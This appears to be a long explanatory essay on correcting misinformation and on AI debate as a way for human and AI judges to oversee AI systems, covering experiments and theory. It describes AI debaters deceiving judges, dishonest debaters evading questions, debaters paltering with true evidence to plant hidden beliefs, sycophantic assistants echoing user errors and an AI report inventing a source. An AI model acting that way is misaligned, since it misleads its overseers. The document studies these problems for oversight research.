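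The 0.39 is also the right figure to compare with the 1.14 to 1.33 from 2017, since both measure correction effects. If Chan and colleagues had pooled their 2017 figures in the same way, with equal weights, they would have got between 0.04 and 0.29, and their large effects would have looked like a near failure too. The remaining gap between 0.39 and 1.14 could arise because people already have opinions about vaccines and climate change but not about an invented warehouse fire. An error in an AI-written report could resemble either case, depending on whether readers already cared about the subject.

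Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the underlying studies differ so much. Together, the averages suggest that corrections usually weaken a false belief without eliminating it. Chan and Albarracin point out that even a real reduction in belief may be too small to change what people do.

### Correcting a paper about corrections

The objection by Butler and colleagues appeared in October 2025, more than two years after the meta-analysis. The journal had received it that January, almost nine months earlier. In the meantime, other researchers relied on the meta-analysis's pessimistic conclusion. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review, cites the meta-analysis as evidence that debunking science misinformation was "overall not successful", then discusses ways to prepare people for misinformation.

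The two sides disagree about how often the meta-analysis misled researchers who cited it. Butler and colleagues examined 52 papers that cited it and concluded that 18 (35%) used it as evidence that corrections of science misinformation do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracin examined the same papers and counted six (12%).

Much of the difference comes from papers that describe debunking as ineffective. Chan and Albarracin don't count most of these as misreadings, because the papers were referring to the debunking effect as the meta-analysis defined it. One paper they didn't count says that debunking is "rarely effective at best". A reader who doesn't know the definition will probably conclude that corrections don't work, so 35% seems closer to the share of papers that could mislead someone.

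To undo this, someone would have to reach the readers of those papers as well as the readers of the original. Finding the problem took much less work because Chan and Albarracin had posted their data and code, so Simmons could separate the two kinds of effect without repeating any of the 75 studies.

### The backfire effect

For some years, researchers worried that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. This backfire effect would be a serious problem for oversight, since announcing an error might do more harm than keeping quiet about it. There are two main versions. In the worldview version, people defend a belief that matters to their identity and end up holding it more strongly. In the familiarity version, a correction must repeat the false claim to deny it, and the repetition makes the claim feel familiar and therefore true.

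The familiarity version owes much to a study by Skurnik and colleagues, described in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021). Thirty minutes after reading a list of vaccine myths and facts, participants had less favourable attitudes to vaccination than a control group. Reading only the facts increased people's intention to get vaccinated. Researchers often cite the study, but it was never published, so it is hard to evaluate.

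Later experiments mostly failed to find the backfire effect. A 2017 study by Pluviano and colleagues reported that contrasting vaccine myths with facts increased false beliefs, but *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation* describes a replication attempt that found no backfire. Prike and colleagues consider the worldview version rare and find little evidence for the familiarity version.

Corrections might be most likely to backfire when they reach people who have never heard the false claim. Someone who reads that a player's absence was not due to a failed drug test might start to suspect drugs. Autry and Duarte had earlier found such an effect with one story, but not with a wider set of materials. Prike and colleagues tested for it in three experiments with 1,156 people in total. Corrections did not backfire when people answered questions immediately or after a week. The third experiment used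 stories chosen to make people distrust the correction, and the evidence of backfire was mixed.

The council can therefore name the invented article in its correction with little risk of spreading the error. A bigger concern is that readers might distrust the correction. If it came from the company that sold the council its AI system, they might suspect the company of hiding something.

### How long a correction lasts

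Belief regression is the partial return of a corrected false belief over time. It is easy to confuse with a shrinking correction effect, which is a narrowing gap in belief between corrected and uncorrected readers. Suppose uncorrected readers rate their belief in a false claim at 70 out of 100, and corrected readers rate theirs at 40. A week later, the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 15. Corrected readers may have drifted back up to 55 while uncorrected readers stayed at 70, which would be belief regression. Or uncorrected readers may have forgotten the claim and dropped to 55 while corrected readers stayed at 40, which would make the correction less necessary.

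The largest set of experiments on this question comes from the 2020 US election. Coppock and colleagues tested fact-checks in eight experiments with 17,629 people. The *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* estimates that 48.9% of the effect remained after one week and 34.3% after more than two weeks, replacing the 66% and 50% reported in 2023. The confidence interval for the later estimate, −7% to 76%, is too wide to tell whether any effect was left.

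Results varied a lot around this average. Of the six claims the researchers followed for more than two weeks, five had a clear correction effect at the start. Only one still had a clear effect at the end, and that effect had barely faded.

The article's main text had kept the 66% and 50% from an earlier analysis, while its appendix gave the one-week figure as 0.49. Comparing the two would have taken a minute. The two-week claim was harder to catch because its statistical support came from code that, through a copy-and-paste mistake, analysed the wrong week's answers.

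Correcting a factual belief may have little effect on people's broader attitudes. According to the errata, fact-checks changed attitudes towards the people and institutions involved by 0.8 points on a rating scale, about a thirteenth of their effect on factual beliefs.

The effects of corrections also faded quickly in newer experiments. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people, in which the effects of fact-checks largely disappeared within two weeks. The fact-checks were of claims about American politicians, such as the false or misleading claim that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police. The effects started to weaken after about five to seven days, according to *Lessons learned* from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

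In *Do Corrective Effects Last?*, however, corrections about immigration to the United States still had a detectable effect after four weeks. This conflicts with the other results less than it seems to, because an effect can still be detectable after it has lost most of its strength. But the immigration corrections probably did fade more slowly than by half each week, since that rate would leave about 6% of the effect after four weeks, which only a very large study could detect.

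To identify belief regression itself, researchers have to follow the same people's ratings over time. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people rated false statements before a correction, immediately afterwards and a month later. Belief fell after the correction and then partly returned, but it never rose above its original level. It returned more in people who didn't remember the correction.

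When people make a decision only once, a correction may only have to last until they make it. If councillors vote on the budget three days after the correction, the gradual return of the false belief hardly matters. If the figure influences debates over the next six months, and each reminder works for two weeks, the council would need about a dozen reminders. Changing the number in the report and the budget would be much less work, because nobody would have to remember the correction.

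### Meeting the falsehood again

People in these experiments often read a correction and then hear nothing more about the subject, but outside the laboratory they may meet the false claim again. Craig and Vijaykumar (2023), in *One Dose Is Not Enough*, asked 468 adults in the UK to rate ten false statements about COVID-19, such as that garlic cures it. Participants then saw World Health Organization infographics that corrected all ten, and rated the statements again. Finally, they read ten WhatsApp-style messages, five repeating the falsehoods and five repeating the corrections.

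The infographics reduced belief in the statements and people's willingness to share them. A single message that repeated the falsehood undid some of this benefit, while a message that repeated the correction preserved it. The experiment took place in one session, so it did not measure what happens over weeks, but it shows that a correction can lose some of its effect before people have had much time to forget it.

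Repeating a claim generally makes it more believable, which is known as the illusory truth effect. Researchers measure it by comparing people's truth ratings for statements they have seen before with their ratings for new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations, after an adjustment for signs of publication bias. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

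Knowledge doesn't fully protect people from finding a statement more believable when it is repeated. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite research that found this effect for highly implausible statements, for statements that contradicted what participants already knew, and after delays of up to a month.

What people do when they first read or hear a statement matters more. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the effect was 0.47 when people had only read or heard the statements, and 0.10 when they had judged whether each one was true. The smaller figure is not clearly different from zero. Asking councillors to mark doubtful claims on their first reading might therefore help even if they catch few errors. But Ye and colleagues note that the protection seems to wear off after about two days.

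When something indicated that a statement was false, the effect of repetition reversed on average, and people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones (−0.18). The reversal was strongest (−1.12) when people learned at the end of the first phase which statements were false, while labels attached to the statements made no reliable difference. These comparisons rest on only seven and five effect sizes, so the contrast could be partly chance. Still, repeating a falsehood seems dangerous mainly when nothing reminds people that it is false.

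An AI system that repeats the lead figure from the uncorrected report doesn't remind readers of the correction, so the council may have to correct a belief that repetition has strengthened.

### What makes a correction work better

Corrections seem to work better when they include an explanation. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* distinguishes a retraction, which only states that something is false, from a refutation, which also explains what is true or why the claim was wrong. In the research it reviews, refutations work better than retractions, and long refutations seem to work better than short ones. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of the researchers behind the 2017 meta-analysis, calls brief corrections largely ineffective.

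In that meta-analysis, more detailed corrections were also associated with more persistent misinformation, which complicates the advice. This could happen if researchers wrote more detailed corrections for more convincing falsehoods, which would persist more however good the correction was. Comparing studies can't settle whether this happened, because nobody assigned the level of detail at random.

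*You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) randomly assigned different styles of correction to 2,228 people who had said in a survey that they would share a false story. The corrections were either direct or hedged, and gave either a simple or a detailed explanation. Neither difference had much effect on whether people responded to the correction or accepted it. People who tended to think analytically and open-mindedly accepted corrections more readily, whatever the style. All of the corrections included some explanation, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding that refutations work better than bare retractions.

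Researchers have argued for three ways to structure a correction. A myth-first correction states the falsehood and then the truth, so that the truth is fresher in memory and readers notice the conflict. A fact-first correction starts with the truth, so that readers already know it when they reach the falsehood. A fact-only correction leaves out the falsehood to avoid making it familiar.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared these formats in four experiments. In the first, 588 Americans read an article that presented climate change as a matter of scientific debate, and then a correction. On a five-point scale of accurate beliefs about the climate, the groups averaged 3.54 (myth first), 3.64 (fact first) and 3.50 (fact only), with no reliable difference. The format did affect answers to one question, which asked what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.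 The correction gave the figure as 97%. People who had read the myth first estimated 77% on average, while those in the other two groups estimated about 88%.

That advantage came from a single question, and no format consistently worked best across the four experiments. In the last one, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that the myth-first format worked better after a delay. They conclude that the format matters little as long as the correction includes the essential parts, and that fact-checkers should put more effort into reaching the people who hold the false belief. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, likewise reports that a correction's tone, apparent source and position on a page make little difference.

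Including the false claim may matter more for how long a correction lasts. Wahlheim and colleagues showed people false headlines, then corrections that gave only the false details (labelled as false), only the true details, or the false details followed by the true ones. They measured belief immediately and again after a week or a month. Corrections that gave both kinds of detail had the most lasting effect on belief, mainly because people were more likely to remember the correction. Those corrections also took longer to read, which might explain part of the advantage. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, an eye-tracking study, supports the idea that reminding people of a falsehood while correcting it helps.

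Remembering a fact-check better does not always make people better at judging claims. In *Active Engagement with Graphs Improves the Long-Term Efficacy of Fact-Checks*, Spearing, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2026) added graphs to fact-checks in two experiments with 471 people. The graphs made the fact-checks easier to remember, but did not consistently make people better at telling accurate headlines from misleading ones. When people also had to answer a multiple-choice question, they did better both immediately and four weeks later. Their beliefs still regressed as much as without the question, but they were more accurate after four weeks because they had been more accurate right after the fact-check.

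Repeating a correction is the most direct way to counter the fading of its effect. In *Do Corrective Effects Last?*, repeated corrections had longer-lasting effects than single ones. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* tested a simpler method, reminders to think again about whether the claims were accurate. These reminders did not repeat the fact-check, but they helped preserve its effect for up to two weeks.

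The council's correction should therefore name the invented article, explain that nobody can find it, give the best available figure for lead exposure, and go to everyone who received the report, with a reminder before the budget vote. Most of the extra work is in finding the right figure and the right people. In these experiments, researchers supply the truth to participants who are already there to read it, so the results measure only part of the work of refuting an error. They also don't show how readily a judge who is deciding between AI-written arguments will abandon a wrong first opinion.

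## Whether human and AI judges change a wrong first opinion

The findings from experiments on corrections apply only in part to a judge who oversees an AI system. Unlike the participants in those experiments, the judge has to work out which answer is true, often after reading a persuasive wrong one.

### From readers of corrections to judges of AI work

Forgetting should matter less to a judge than to a newspaper reader, because a judge can write the verdict down. Once a reviewer marks the council's lead figure as unsupported, colleagues can rely on that mark even if the reviewer later forgets the reason for it. Many judges also have no stake in the claim. Someone who checks a stranger's code, for example, is not defending a belief that matters to their identity. Finally, judges read to decide what is true, and in Ye and colleagues' analysis, reading for that purpose nearly removed the effect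 of repetition.

Other differences make the judge's position worse. The judge usually sees the AI's answer first, with the best arguments for it, and hears an objection later or not at all. By the time an objection arrives, other people may have acted on the answer, and changing the verdict doesn't undo what they did.

A judge's first mistake can also affect an AI system's advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items in survival scenarios with help from an AI assistant. The more of a user's errors the assistant repeated, the worse its advice and the user's final ranking were. These are correlations, but they suggest that judges should not share their first opinion with the AI they consult.

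Judges may also never learn that they were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an AI adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong.

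Without that feedback, an AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. An overseer who never learns the outcomes might therefore trust an unreliable AI as much as a reliable one.

### Changed answers in two debate experiments

Debate is meant to help by giving the judge both sides at once. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Judges first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. About half chose the false one. They then answered a more specific question,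 such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research into them.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two specific answers over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn. The judge read the debate and answered again. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed, and each judge saw only one debate.

The study had 507 human judges in five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, adjusted for the number of tests). In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single AI system argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and replied to the judge's questions. The 80 judges in this condition went from 51.3% to 48.8% accuracy, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

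Even after debate, 39 of the 92 judges (42%) had the wrong answer. Among those who had started with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of the gain might have come from guessing. Someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so a group that starts at 41% correct will tend to improve if its members guess again. Of the 92 judges, 54 started out wrong, and 23 changed their answers. If those 23 had switched regardless of the arguments, we would expect 13 or 14 of them to move from wrong to right. In fact 19 did, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

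Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. Another 89 judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The claim rests on the second figure being slightly higher than the 57.6% among judges who answered the question they had seen debated. But the 58.4% result was not distinguishable from chance (p = 1.0 after adjustment), and its confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so it is compatible with a useful transfer or with none.

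*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers COVID-19, a subject on which people have stronger opinions. The researchers recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued for its assigned side, citing both reliable and unreliable web sources, and the judges could question it between rounds.

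Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

The split by belief is less informative than it seems, because a judge's general view of the pandemic hardly predicted whether they would get a particular claim wrong. Before the debates, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and mainstream judges 64.2%. In Carro and colleagues' debate group, the corresponding figures were 20% and 62%, so their study is the better test of whether debate can overcome a false general belief. However, their judges didn't hold their opinions strongly, with an average confidence of 58 out of 100 before the debate.

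Rahman and colleagues also didn't assign judges to the two formats at random. They picked 51 of the 68 people who had done the consultancy sessions to judge the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection, and the judges' earlier practice, may explain part of their advantage over the consultancy group, but can't explain why their own answers improved during a debate. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by using different people for each format.

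From the percentages in both papers, one can calculate how many answers changed in each direction:

| Study and format | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
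| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

In neither study did debate correct a larger share of wrong answers than consultancy. Debate did better because fewer judges abandoned right answers.

In a debate, a judge who starts out wrong always hears the case for the truth, along with a rebuttal. In consultancy, the judge hears that case only about half the time, but unopposed. When the consultant in Rahman and colleagues' study argued for the truth, 75% of judges who had started out wrong changed their answer, compared with 45% in debates. When the consultant argued for a falsehood, only 49% of judges who had started out right kept their answer. An honest consultant therefore corrects more errors than a debate does, but the judge can't tell in advance whether the consultant is honest.

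In psychology experiments, usually nobody defends a false claim after it has been corrected, so the situation resembles that of a judge hearing from the honest consultant. These experiments probably overstate how readily a judge will give up a wrong answer while a capable AI system is still arguing for it.

Judges are less likely to change a wrong answer when they are confident in it. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, 62% of mistaken judges with low initial confidence changed their answer, compared with 33% of those with high initial confidence.

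### Judges' time and later beliefs

Neither study compared how much time judges needed with and without debate. Rahman and colleagues report an average session of about 11 minutes in both formats. At that rate, the 448 debates took about 82 hours. Judges gave 31 more correct answers at the end than at the start, or roughly one more for every 2.6 hours of human time.

It is hard to say whether this is a good use of judges' time, because no group spent 11 minutes checking the claims another way. Carro and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources, and Rahman and colleagues' judges saw the arguments but not the underlying articles. Some judges might have found the answer sooner with a search engine.

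Neither study retested the judges later, so nobody knows how many would have returned to their old answers after a month. This hardly matters for a single recorded verdict, but an overseer who assesses similar claims every week needs to remember what was wrong with the last one, or at least get better at spotting such errors. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that conversations with an AI system lowered people's belief in misinformation but did not make them better at telling what is true in the long term.

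### Several judges instead of one

An organisation could also ask several people to judge each debate. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting judges who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three. The majority in these groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When votes were weighted by confidence, so that one judge with a confidence of 90 outvoted two with a confidence of 40 each, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges.

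The weighting made a difference of only two groups out of 72 after the debate, so it may not be better than an ordinary vote. Voting also doesn't account for all of the improvement over the 57.6% for single judges, because the groups included people from the study's other experiments. In one of those experiments, individual judges were already right 63% of the time after the debate.

If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). When *p* is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time, so using three judges instead of one raises accuracy by five percentage points. Voting makes the result worse when *p* is 0.4, because accuracy falls to 35%. Groups in which most members started with the false general belief were right only 44% of the time after the debate, even with weighted votes.

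Confidence can also help to select which verdicts to accept. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all judgments. An organisation that accepted only those would need another way to decide the other 72%.

Talking to each other did not make the judges more accurate. In one experiment, small groups discussed the question in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

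Carro and colleagues then ran discussions among panels of three or seven AI judges, instructing some judges to start from the true general belief and others from the false one. When every judge was a copy of the same model, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of three, 25.8% of outnumbered judges given the true belief abandoned the right answer, while 17.7% of those given the false belief switched to the right answer. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

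This could mean that wrong answers were more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The judges given the false belief may also have followed their instructions more rigidly. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed. With seven judges, 27.8% of the mistaken minority switched to the right answer, while 11.1% of the correct minority switched to a wrong one. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Their judges also had different personas, which included a religion and a political affiliation, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from the mixture of models.

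Requiring a panel of three identical models to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But the researchers counted the 4% of panels that never reached agreement as wrong, which could account for much of the drop. An organisation could send those cases to a person.

### AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so it matters whether debate improves their verdicts too. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models, this time without telling them what to believe:

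| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. People's answers improved more, but seven of the eight models still ended up more accurate than the human judges on these questions. The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, which left them less to gain from a debate.

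The smallest models did badly partly because they favoured whichever argument they read first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true argument came first and 27% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect in the corresponding test, where the researchers had given it a starting belief.

The results were also mixed when the models were told to start from a false belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. A model that keeps giving the wrong answer may just be following the instruction, so the test is weak evidence of how it would handle its own mistakes.

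Earlier results suggest that debate helps AI judges more when it gives them information they lack. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judges could not see. According to Carro and colleagues, AI judges benefited from debate in that setting, where they started near chance. Human judges still did better than AI judges in every format.

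In Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4o was about as accurate as people after a debate (69.8% against 70.1%). Its accuracy reached 78.5% when it imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs and the debaters knew these details. Whether people or AI models judge better therefore seems to depend on the model and the information it already has.

AI judges can also keep a first answer for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave the models advice, supposedly from another model, along with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. Across these tests, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5%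 when the researchers hid it.

The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in confidence with Bayes' rule, which determines how far evidence should shift a probability, and found that the models tended to lose more confidence than the rule justifies. For example, suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other of two answers. The model's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer.

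A written record preserves an AI judge's verdict, but a model that sees its earlier verdict while reviewing the case is less likely to change it. Hiding the verdict during the review would avoid this, though some of the extra changes would be random. The models in Kumaran and colleagues' study sometimes switched answers even when their first choice was hidden and the advice contained no information.

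### True evidence that misleads

A judge can also reach the right verdict but form a false belief about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, so it can choose a set that serves a second aim. In their example, the debater argues that a bridge is unsafe, and its second aim is to convince the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can do both by choosing evidence of the danger that also points to poor maintenance.

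Suppose the real cause was a design fault. The debater could accurately describe rusted bolts and late inspections but leave out the engineer's calculations. The judge would correctly conclude that the bridge was unsafe but blame the wrong people. This is paltering, and the opposing debater may have no reason to object, because it is arguing that the bridge is safe.

Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version of this problem. One debater reports a long series of probability estimates, and the other can challenge any estimate that is too far off. The first debater shifts each estimate slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. If the shift is small enough, it hardly affects who wins, because an honest opponent can't distinguish it from ordinary sampling error. But with a shift of Δ in each of *T* estimates, the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least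 in proportion to Δ²*T*, until the fact is fully revealed. A debater that halves the shift can therefore make up for it by reporting four times as many estimates.

Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over the last *W* estimates as well as individual estimates. The smallest consistent shift this can catch is proportional to 1/√*W*, so averaging over 100 estimates can catch a shift about a tenth as large as the smallest one caught by checking estimates one at a time. However, the verifier has to do more work.

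The proof concerns how much information a transcript carries, and that information may be accurate. It doesn't show that a person would notice the hidden signal or form a false belief, and Holland and colleagues did not test their model on people. The bridge example makes it plausible that judges could be misled this way, but no one has yet measured how often they would be.

Neither debate experiment looked for such side effects, since both counted only right and wrong answers to the researchers' questions. But Carro and colleagues did ask some judges a related question after the debate. Researchers could use the same method to find out what else judges had come to believe. For example, after a debate about whether the bridge was safe, they could ask judges who was to blame for the damage.

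## Debate that reduces a long argument to one checkable step

The human judges in those experiments read both sides' arguments and decided which to believe. In the original proposal for debate, the judge has less to do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems look for flaws in each other's case, so that the dispute narrows to a claim simple enough for a person to check.

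### The opponent looks for the error

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. For example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to check only how long a passport takes, rather than compare every destination.

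A debater can win by showing that just one of the opponent's arguments is flawed, however many the opponent made. This removes the advantage of a Gish gallop, since a debater who makes twenty claims gives the opponent twenty chances to win. But Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find the rule unnatural and keep believing a debater's persuasive argument after the opponent refutes a weaker one.

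The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Brandolini's law, which seems to say the opposite, could also be true, because outside a debate the person refuting an error often has to find it alone and then persuade people who may not be listening. In a debate, a system about as capable as the liar searches for the error, and the judge hears both sides. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting. Even if it does, debate helps only the judge reach the right verdict, and somebody still has to correct anyone else who believed the error.

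In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example from programming. An AI model had to write a program that builds a tree, a branching structure of *n* points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The program was supposed to reject every impossible request, but it rejected only those with *s* below *n*. A weaker AI model, acting as the judge, traced the sample inputs and accepted the program.

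In another run, a critic pointed out that the sizes must add up to at least 2*n* − 1, because the root's subtree contains all *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 points has a subtree of at least one point. With three points the minimum is 5, yet the program would accept a request for a total of 3. The judge worked out the minimum again, traced that one input and rejected the program.

### Cross-examination

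Free-form debates don't always narrow this way. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that dishonest debaters often avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their argument. The researchers tried stricter formats in which each round focuses on one claim from the round before, and the judge decides only the last, very narrow claim.

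Cross-examination makes it harder to evade questions, because one side has to commit to every intermediate result before the other side responds:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, including the final answer.
2. Bob either accepts the calculation or names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is faulty, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice wins.

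Suppose a council wants the total cost of replacing lead pipes in 1,024 streets. Alice adds the costs one street at a time and writes down each running total. If the final total is wrong, at least one running total must differ from the previous total plus the cost of the street just added. Bob points to one such total, and the judge checks it with one addition. If Alice had not written the totals down first, she could respond to Bob's objection by changing an earlier total.

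A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows that making a liar commit to an answer can help the honest side win. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Then an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the classifier, which acted as the judge. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. The judge was a program looking at pixels, so the result doesn't show how people would judge arguments.

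When a full record would be too long, Alice can reveal it in pieces. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six. Bob asks for the count in each half, and Alice says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The second figure is wrong, so Bob disputes it. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second figure. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that a single number, such as 15, is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5.

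Each split halves the range, so a dispute about the number of primes below a million takes about 20 splits. The judge checks at each split that the counts for the two halves add up to the total, and at the end checks whether a single number is prime. But Bob has to know which half's count is wrong, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out.

Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long it takes. A judge who can only check a single system's answer is limited to problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

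### How many bits a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge has to read from the question and the debate transcript to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

They describe a calculation as a circuit of gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both inputs are 1. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and the debate query complexity is at most log₂(size) + 3.

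Cross-examination achieves this bound. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate. Since *k* bits can distinguish 2ᵏ gates, the judge reads log₂(size) bits to learn Bob's choice. The judge then reads three more bits (Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs) and checks them against the gate's rule.

If Alice's answer is right and she reports every value correctly, Bob has no faulty gate to name. If her answer is wrong, at least one gate must be faulty, because otherwise every value would follow correctly from the original question, which the judge can read directly, and the final answer would be right.

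The judge therefore reads at most 13 bits for a circuit with 1,024 gates (2¹⁰) and at most 23 bits for one with 1,048,576 gates (2²⁰). Doubling the number of gates raises this limit by one bit.

The main theorem extends this to everything that debates of manageable length can settle. For any such problem, there is a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question. The converse also holds, so no harder problem allows so little reading. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice writes out the calculation that a judge would have made after reading the whole debate, and Bob names a faulty step in it. (Formally, the class is PSPACE/poly, in which the judge may also use a fixed table of advice for each length of question.)

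The judge can't do much better than this. If the judge chooses each bit to read based on the bits already read, there is one possible first position, at most two possible second positions, at most four possible third positions, and so on. With ℓ reads, there are at most 2^ℓ − 1 possible positions. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, those positions must include all *n* bits, so ℓ must be greater than log₂(*n*).

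For instance, a judge needs at least 21 reads to decide whether a string of 1,048,576 bits contains an odd number of ones. 23 reads are enough, because a circuit with 1,048,575 gates can do the calculation. Choosing positions at random hardly helps, since even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log₂(*n*) − 3 reads for a string of *n* bits, which is 17 here.

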